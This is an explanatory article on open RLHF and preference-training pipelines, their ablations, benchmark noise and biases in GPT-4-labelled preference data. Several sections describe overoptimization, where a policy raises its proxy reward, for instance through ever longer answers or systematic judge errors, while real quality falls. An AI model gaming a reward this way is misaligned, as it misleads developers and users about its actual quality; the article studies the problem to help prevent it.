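# Open Replications of RLHF Pipelines and What Their Ablations Show About Overoptimization

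## How preference training works and how overoptimization arises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. It belongs to a wider family of methods, called preference training, that train models on comparisons between responses. The judgments can come from people or from an LLM judge, a language model that rates responses. Preference training comes after pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large amounts of text. When given a question, a model that has only been pretrained may answer it or may just continue with more text of the same kind.

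Comparisons are an imperfect signal of quality because they cover few prompts and raters make mistakes, so a model can learn to produce responses that score well without being good. This leads to overoptimization, in which the training score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Since 2023, several groups have published complete preference-training pipelines, with data, code and models. Their ablations, which remove or change one part of a recipe to measure its effect, are the main public evidence on which choices keep a model from exploiting an imperfect reward.

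### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence of stages used to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Most later pipelines adapt this sequence. An invented prompt can illustrate the stages: "A recipe for 4 people uses 300 g of flour. How much do I need for 10?" The answer is 750 g.

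Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. A person writes a good answer, perhaps "750 g. That is 75 g per person, times ten", and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in that answer. InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the finished SFT model becomes the policy, which training continues to change. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the policy has drifted.

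The next stage collects preference pairs. The SFT model answers the flour question twice. Response A gives 750 g with a line of working, and response B gives only "about 700 g". A rater picks A, so A is labeled the chosen response and B the rejected one. (InstructGPT's labelers, from a team of 40 contractors, ranked several responses at a time, on 33,000 prompts.) A reward model then learns from many such pairs to score individual responses.

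In policy optimization, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage needs prompts but no further human labels. The gains can be large. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The reward model and the penalized objective

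The usual reward model is the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which ties the probability that a rater prefers A to B to the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is:

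loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 73%, and the loss is 0.31 if the rater did prefer A. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes strongly to reverse their order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which is one reason pipelines normalize them before use.

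The pair also does not show why A won. A was correct, but it was also longer and showed its working, so a reward model that rewards length would fit this comparison as well as one that rewards correct arithmetic.

Policy optimization therefore adds a restraint. The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). If the policy has become eight times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response, that response contributes log 8, or about 2.1. At β = 0.1 the KL penalty then takes about 0.2 off its reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject,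 notes that this direction of the KL divergence charges most when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference model finds unlikely. He describes it as the most popular regularizer in RLHF implementations as of 2026.

The policy that maximizes this objective is exactly proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are e^(1/β) times what they were under the reference policy. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and it is the same whether the response deserved the extra point or the reward model awarded it by mistake.

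### PPO, GRPO and rewards that a program can check

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. In the language-model version, the policy first samples a batch of responses. The reward model scores each finished response, and the pipeline subtracts the KL cost token by token. A separate value model, usually about as large as the policy, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing those estimates with the rewards that arrive gives each token an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than expected. The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, by maximizing the average of

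min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With ε = 0.2, once the probability of a token with positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further does not increase the objective for the current batch. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39 because its performance collapsed on one task.

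The PPO clip limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, while the KL term penalizes the policy's total distance from the reference model. Many small clipped updates can still take the policy far from the reference model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its standing within the group:

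advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of a response gets that response's advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective. Suppose the policy answers the flour question four times, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. If two are correct, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are correct, every advantage is 0, so the rewards give no training signal. The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 responses per question and added the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of including it in the reward.

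Their rewards came from a learned reward model, but GRPO works with any score. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the reward now common for mathematics, in which a verifier returns 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name describes only the source of the reward, so RLVR can use either PPO or GRPO. For the flour question, a program would extract the final number and compare it with 750. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open Tülu 3 recipe, named the method. The team trained with PPO, kept the KL penalty, and gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. The roughly 30,000 prompts were grade-school and competition math problems and instructions with checkable constraints.

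Replacing a learned reward model with a program that checks answers removes the model's mistakes, but the checker measures only part of what people want. For example, if the correct answer to a problem is 750 g, a response that reaches it through a page of clutter still gets the full reward of 10. In the Tülu 3 experiments, average scores across a wider set of evaluations usually fell when a weaker KL penalty let the policy drift farther from its starting point.

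### DPO: training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the exact solution above and ran it backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the leftover term cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

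DPO loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training on the flour pair raises the probability of A relative to B, with both measured against the reference model. The updates from this pair shrink as the policy ranks A above B by a wider margin.

β again ties the policy to its starting point, though it acts through a different route. To assign A a 73% chance of winning, the policy needs a gap of 1 between the two log-ratios at β = 1 and a gap of 10 at β = 0.1. A value that suits PPO, where β trades off against a reward model with its own scale, therefore carries no information about a good value for DPO.

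### The overoptimization curve

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model improves its training score even on new prompts, but a higher score no longer means the model is better at the intended goal. The idea comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

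*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) began the quantitative study of overoptimization in language models by measuring how true quality changes as a policy optimizes a proxy for it. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the gold reward, counted as true quality by definition. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, the score that the policy optimized. The researchers could then compare the gold and proxy rewards at each stage of the policy's training.

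They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward followed

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

with a natural logarithm. The α and β here are coefficients fitted to the data. This β is not the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues in fact set to zero in nearly all of their reinforcement learning runs.

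This example uses α = 1 and β = 0.5 for illustration and assumes that the proxy reward increases linearly with d, since the measured proxy rewards grew roughly linearly.

| d | KL divergence (d²) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 (e) | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 (e²) | 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 81 | 9.00 | −0.89 |

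Gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = e. By d = e² it has fallen back to zero, so the policy is no better than before training. Proxy reward nearly triples between those two points, so someone monitoring only the proxy would see no sign of the decline.

The peak falls at d = e^(α/β − 1). Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in this example moves the peak out to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79, about a third higher. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had smaller β while α hardly changed, so their peaks were farther out and higher. More preference data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less, with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence.

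Two mechanisms could produce this shape. The first is noise, modeled here as independent random error added to the gold reward. If the error and the gold reward have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average half a point of real improvement, so gains shrink but never turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a second mechanism, responses unlike any that the reward model trained on. In the flour pair, the longer answer was the better one. If that held across the training data, the reward model would keep scoring longer answers higher after extra text had stopped helping, and a policy could raise its score by writing ever longer answers.

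Gao and colleagues state limits to the formula. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to that point. Equal KL divergence also does not mean equal optimization across methods. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, achieved its gains at far smaller divergence than reinforcement learning and followed a different curve, d(α − βd). In their setup the KL penalty acted like early stopping, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Because the gold reward was itself a model, the experiment captured the gap between the reward model and its labels but not the further gap between those labels and what people want.

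### Why DPO is not exempt

DPO can also overoptimize, even though it trains no separate reward model. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward model. DPO fits it to the same limited set of preference pairs, and the resulting policy is by construction optimal for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in win rate as KL divergence increased, and Gao's formula fitted it well.

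Their explanation is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain two contradictory judgments, one for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. This is true of a policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B, but also of one that puts nearly all of it on C, which no rater saw, and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

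### A ceiling set by the data

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of preference data without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where response quality follows a normal distribution with spread s, they prove that no policy can gain more than

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

over its starting point. K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows in proportion to √K, Gao's d, which matches the early part of the 2022 curve. Once K passes the logarithm, the data set the ceiling, and further movement from the reference model can add risk but no attainable gain. The bound gives the best achievable result, so it flattens where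 Gao's measured curve turns down.

A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on them. The peak gold reward closely tracked √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Log M fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The data are therefore stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact formula. Under either formula, extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns, with √(log M) rising by only about 40% over the 500-fold increase in M.

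Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-n selection and by reweighting fixed pools of 8,192 responses per prompt. They leave testing the ceiling with human preferences and with actual policy training, such as PPO or DPO, to future work.

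## The open pipelines and how much their comparisons can show

Nine reports published between July 2023 and September 2026 describe the main open pipelines. In each, a team applied SFT to a pretrained model, then DPO, reinforcement learning or both, and tested some of its own choices.

The earliest open pipelines follow the InstructGPT sequence. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University studied PPO on 7-billion-parameter models in Part I (2023) and the reward model in Part II (2024). In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face dropped both the reward model and PPO and ran DPO on responses that GPT-4 had scored. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues returned to an older OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. They chose it because a bad summary is easier to recognize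 than a bad answer to an open-ended instruction, and because training on short texts takes less compute. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues repeated DPO over several rounds, using a reward model to rank the policy's new responses each time.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in sequence on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The Allen Institute for AI then applied a similar sequence to models it had pretrained itself, first in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the next generation. The newest pipeline, Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), trained a public model in eight successive stages. That model uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token.

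| Pipeline | Date | Base model | Stages | Source of reward | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets of RLHF I | July 2023 | LLaMA models, 7B | SFT, reward model, PPO | Reward model trained on preference pairs | Code, reward models |
| Zephyr | October 2023 | Mistral 7B | SFT, DPO | GPT-4 scores | Data, code, checkpoints |
| Secrets of RLHF II | January 2024 | Llama 2 7B | SFT, reward model, PPO | Reward model trained on preference pairs | Code, re-annotated preference data |
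| N+ | March 2024 | Pythia 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | SFT, reward model, PPO | Reward model trained on human comparisons | Code, checkpoints, training metrics |
| RLHF Workflow | May 2024 | Llama 3 8B | SFT, reward model, repeated DPO | Reward model trained on open preference data | Data, code, checkpoints |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | LLM judge, then program checks | Data, code, reward model, checkpoint after each stage |
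| OLMo 2 | January 2025 | OLMo 2, 7B to 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | LLM judge, then program checks on mathematics | Data including pretraining text, code, checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | December 2025 | Olmo 3 7B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Pairs from a strong and a weak model, then program checks and an LLM judge | Data including pretraining text, code, logs, checkpoints throughout |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, 106B | SFT, six RL stages, RLHF | Program checks and LLM judges, then an open reward model | Recipe, settings, software versions, names of 17 public SFT datasets |

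Olmo 3.1 Think 32B continues the training of Olmo 3 Think 32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team extended the reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300. Scores were still rising when they stopped for lack of computing power.

### What a full-stack release lets others check

A "full-stack" pipeline covers every stage from the pretrained model to the final policy, with enough published at each stage for another group to rerun it. The nine pipelines meet that standard to different degrees. Tülu 3 comes with checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR at each of its three sizes, so anyone can test what a single stage changed. Rufus-Air is open mainly through its documentation. Chang and colleagues name the SFT datasets, give the settings for every stage, and describe the reinforcement learning prompts as a mixture of public and synthetic problems.

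Ettinger and colleagues reserve the term "fully open" for releases that include the training data as well as the final weights. Pretraining data can distort experiments on rewards. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that when a base model's pretraining data include the test questions, RLVR with a meaningless reward can raise scores as much as RLVR with a correct one. A researcher who could not inspect the pretraining data might credit the reward with an improvement that came from memorization.

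Reports from closed laboratories leave out most of this. Chang and colleagues complain that sections on post-training, the stages after pretraining, often read more like a system card (a summary of a model's tests and risks) than a recipe. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the developers of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released the models' post-training data.

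A list of hyperparameters would not be enough, because results also depend on small details of the code. Lambert and colleagues found that their training code produced weaker models than other frameworks did, and traced most of the difference to how the code averaged the loss. The term "mean loss" can describe different calculations. Suppose a batch holds one response of 10 tokens and one of 990. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives each token equal weight. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives a token in the short response 99 times the weight of a token in the long one.

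Some of these details can also cause problems that look like overoptimization. Many implementations use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training ignores padding, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that its summaries then run too long. Someone who saw only the long summaries might blame the reward model.

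When training data are open, researchers can also search them for test questions. Lambert and colleagues removed 11.3% of one public mathematics dataset because those prompts overlapped with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They cannot search a closed model's training data, so they draw no firm conclusions from its scores.

### Benchmark averages in place of a gold reward

Gao and colleagues could check a gold reward throughout training, but most of the open pipelines report an average over public benchmarks instead. Tülu 3's average gives equal weight to twelve scores: three for knowledge, two each for reasoning, mathematics, coding, and instruction following and chat, and one for safety.

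When benchmarks are weighted equally, one can account for most of a change in the average. At 70 billion parameters, the average rose from 72.6 after SFT to 76.2 after DPO. More than half of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, which adds 1.9 points to an average of twelve scores. The safety score fell by 5.4 points during DPO. Which model is better therefore depends on how much weight a user gives each benchmark.

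A falling average score does not prove overoptimization, because formatting alone can lower a score. The Tülu 3 models tended to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, even on a mathematics test that did not call for it. This interfered with their reasoning and caused errors in the program that extracted their answers. On the MATH benchmark, a more flexible extraction method sometimes raised scores by as much as 10 points with no change to the model.

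The opposite error occurs when the training data resemble the benchmark. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. When Lambert and colleagues removed synthetic data that included IFEval's types of constraint, the score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6. Removing the same data barely changed the score on IFEval-OOD, which they built in the same format with 52 different constraints. That score went from 17.6 to 18.0.

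To detect such cases, the team split its benchmarks into a development suite, which guided decisions, and an unseen suite, used only to test the results. Across five matched pairs of tests, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on the unseen ones rose from 29.9 after SFT to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose from 41.0 after SFT to 44.4 after DPO and did not change after RLVR. The recipe as a whole therefore generalized, even though some individual choices did not. The OLMo 2 team also held back a group of tasks, found that most of its gains carried over to them, and urged other developers to declare which tests they had kept unseen.

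Overoptimization therefore has to be inferred. Between Olmo 3 and 3.1, the longer reinforcement learning run raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on IFBench, another test of instruction following, from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The policy may have learned to score well with its checkers and training judge while its real quality declined, or it may have shifted toward a style that follows instructions strictly but that the AlpacaEval judge scores lower. Distinguishing these explanations would require the training reward, the KL divergence and an independent measure of quality on the same prompts at several points in the run.

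The summarization study is closer to Gao's design because its policies have one task and its main measure of quality is separate from the reward model that trained them. That measure is the share of summaries that GPT-3.5 prefers to a human-written reference, so it still depends on a model's judgment. When Lambert and colleagues built HREF, an instruction-following benchmark, they compared several automatic scoring methods with human judgments, collecting four for each pair of responses. The best combination of methods agreed with the human majority 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (67%). An LLM judge can therefore stand in for a typical rater, but typical raters disagree on about a third of comparisons.

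### How large a difference has to be

Two runs of an identical recipe give different scores. One cause is the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different seeds and compared the benchmark averages:

| Model | Scores by seed | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 59.9, 60.1, 59.8, 59.8, 59.8 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
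| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 71.8, 70.0, 72.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. If a difference must exceed two of those deviations to be taken seriously, the threshold is about 0.4 points for the smaller model and nearly 4 for the larger. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the second figure is an order of magnitude. Even so, many of the differences used to choose between recipes are smaller than that.

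At each size, the team kept the seed with the best score. The chosen 70-billion-parameter model scored 72.6, which is 1.1 points above the average of its three runs, so a single new run of an equally good recipe would usually score lower. The seed figures also apply only to SFT. Comparing two DPO runs that start from the same SFT checkpoint avoids this noise, though each DPO run adds its own.

Testing is a second cause of variation. Most of Tülu 3's development benchmarks take the model's most likely token at each step, so repeated tests give nearly the same answers. Reasoning models usually do better with some random sampling, which makes their scores vary from test to test. Ettinger and colleagues tested 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations. The last column below applies the same threshold of two standard deviations to a comparison between single tests of two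 models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Standard deviation | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 1.48 | 4.2 |
| AlpacaEval | Chat, scored by an LLM judge | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| BigBenchHard | Mixed reasoning | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| PopQA | Facts about obscure subjects | 0.16 | 0.4 |

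By this measure, the five-point drop in AlpacaEval from Olmo 3 to 3.1 is probably more than test noise, while the drop in GPQA from 58.1 to 56.7 could easily be chance. These noise estimates are lower bounds when comparing recipes, because they come from repeated tests of finished models and leave out the variation from retraining.

Repeated testing reduces the noise but takes more computing. The Olmo 3 team ran LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ten times per model and reduced its deviation to 0.29. If the ten runs are independent, a single run would have a deviation of about 0.9. Lambert notes in his textbook that repeating every benchmark this way would greatly increase costs, and that settings such as the batch size and how a model is split across processors can also shift scores. Even without repeating every benchmark this way, testing took 10 to 20% of the computing budget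 while the Olmo 3 team developed its 7-billion-parameter recipe.

Small benchmarks remain noisy even with many attempts per problem. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Chang and colleagues tested one SFT checkpoint twice on the 2025 problems under the same conditions, with eight attempts per problem, and the two scores differed by 4.6 points.

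Huang and colleagues could use a more thorough design because their models were small. They ran SFT, reward model training and PPO with four seeds at each of three model sizes, and kept the failed runs for analysis. They also used a single learning rate throughout, whereas the original OpenAI work had tuned one for each stage. Differences between sizes are therefore less likely to reflect one lucky run or more careful tuning of one model. Their setting is narrow, though, since reference summaries have at most 53 tokens and a reasoning model may write tens of thousands.

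Scores from different reports are even harder to compare. Chang and colleagues found published AIME 2025 scores of 92.9, 90.4 and 89.5 for the same Qwen model. On Tau2-Bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, replacing the model that simulated the customer changed one score by 23.7 points. Comparisons are safest between runs by the same team on the same tests.

Even within one team's work, a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an ablation. Rufus-Air's stages run in series, so each result shows a stage's effect from only one starting point. Chang and colleagues mark which of their conclusions rest on training experience instead of full ablations. They say their order of stages worked, but don't claim it is the best. They also did not follow a single set of benchmarks through all eight stages, so they don't attribute some later changes to any one stage. Their study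 of how to normalize the training signal in the search stage is stronger evidence, because it compares two versions that differ only in that setting, at matched points in training.

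## Preference data labelled by AI judges and the biases it passes on

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 used preference comparisons from LLM judges. Any bias in these comparisons can reach the policy, because a reward model (or DPO's implicit one) learns to reproduce its labels. The KL penalty offers limited protection because it can't correct wrong labels.

### How UltraFeedback collects its ratings

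*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) supplied Zephyr's preference data and the template for Tülu 3's preference data. It started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each from two sets of synthetic instructions. It also included every question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

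For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca 7B and deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. If all responses in one style were good and all those in another were bad, a reward model could learn the style and ignore the quality. With 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 both in the pool, the same style appears on good and bad responses.

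GPT-4 then rated all four responses in a single request, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the response admits what it doesn't know) and helpfulness. Written standards described what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for every score. In one record on Hugging Face, for a prompt asking for a C++ program about countries on the Mediterranean, GPT-4 gave a response 2 for helpfulness because it "lacks useful and comprehensive information". GPT-4 also read each response alone in a separate request, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

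Cui and colleagues compared aspect scores with overall scores by training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each, mixed with the same human preference data. Across four datasets, the model trained on aspect scores matched human choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. Most of the gap came from one dataset, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. They suggest that scoring aspects separately may give a more precise assessment, and that rating four responses side by side may keep GPT-4's standards consistent.

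### From four ratings to one pair

DPO trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, which have to be selected using the scores. Zephyr's developers used the overall score. The Tülu 3 team averaged the four aspect scores, took the response with the highest mean as the chosen one, and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means.

The two scores can pick different winners. Suppose four models answer the earlier prompt, "A recipe for 4 people uses 300 g of flour. How much do I need for 10?", and GPT-4 gives these invented ratings:

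| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "750 g." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| B: 750 g, with headings and baking tips, one of them wrong | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 9 |
| C: "About 700 g." | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| D: "120 g." | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A is the chosen response if pairs are ranked by mean rating, but B is chosen if they are ranked by overall score. If the overall score is used and the random draw then makes A the rejected response, the pair trains the policy to prefer a longer answer containing an error to a short correct one. Averaging can also hide a bad score. A response rated 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.0, and it would beat a response rated 4, 4, 4 and 3.

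The four responses form six pairs, and the two rules order only one of them differently, A against B. But each rule keeps only one pair per prompt, which always includes the top response, so one difference at the top is enough to change the chosen response.

This happened often in the real data. Argilla, which makes data-annotation tools, reports in its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* that some of UltraFeedback's top-rated responses had a harshly negative critique but an overall score of 10, the maximum. In the flour example, recording D's score as 10 would make "120 g" the chosen answer. Argilla traced the fault to about 2,000 examples. While working on a correction, it switched from the overall score to the mean of the aspect scores, which changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts.

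The faulty scores explain little of that change. Even if each of the 2,000 examples belonged to a different prompt, they would affect only about 3% of the dataset. Most of the remaining changes must come from GPT-4's overall and aspect scores, which often favored different responses, or from ties that the two rules broke differently.

Argilla then trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. Notus won 91.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference smaller than the test noise that the Olmo 3 team measured on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. Replacing half of the chosen responses had almost no visible effect on chat scores, either because the two sets of labels were about equally good or because these benchmarks were not sensitive enough to show a difference.

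UltraFeedback also contained questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Lambert, posting as natolambert, warned the maintainers of a public leaderboard that Zephyr and a model his own team was building had trained on these questions. Argilla did not know about the overlap when it trained Notus, and now describes the model's TruthfulQA results as probably inaccurate. The Tülu 3 team removed the questions from its version of the dataset.

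### Nectar and Starling

Nectar uses rankings instead of ratings. According to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the dataset contains 183,000 chat prompts with seven responses each, from models including GPT-4. GPT-4 ranked the seven responses to each prompt, and the developers took steps to limit the effect of the order in which the responses appeared in the request. Each ranking yields 21 pairs, for a total of 3.8 million comparisons.

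A ranking needs no rule for combining scores, since the higher-ranked response in any pair is the chosen one. Using every pair also reduces the effect of a disagreement about the top responses. In the flour example, swapping A and B would reverse only one pair in six. But a ranking doesn't record how far apart the responses are, so the order A, B, C, D doesn't show that A barely beat B or that both were far ahead of D.

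In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained a reward model on Nectar and used it to improve OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, by reinforcement learning. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 88.5% to 92.0%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.3 to 63.9, which is within the usual test noise.

GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also judged both of the benchmarks that improved. The results therefore show that the policy did not overoptimize the reward model so badly that GPT-4 rated its responses lower, but they don't show whether people would agree with GPT-4's ratings.

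Cui and colleagues tested this on their own model, trained with PPO using an UltraFeedback reward model. Three people judged its answers against those of older OpenAI models, and the team compared their majority verdicts with those of two LLM judges on the same 266 pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons that the PPO model won.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
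|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1 | 59.6 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| People | 78.5 | 68.1 | 46.3 | 64.3 |

GPT-4's average is close to the human one only because its errors go in opposite directions: it was 15 points above the human result on UltraChat and 11 points below it on Evol-Instruct. Claude, from a different developer, erred in the same direction as GPT-4 on all three test sets and was farther from the human result on two of them. The individual figures are rough, since each set has fewer than about 100 pairs. Even so, agreement between two AI judges is weak evidence that either is right.

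### Which judge errors a policy can learn

In a sample of 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (55% to 58%). Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would give 33%. For training, the pattern of disagreement matters more than the rate. Random errors make the labels noisier, which reduces how much the policy can gain from them, but the policy can exploit systematic errors.

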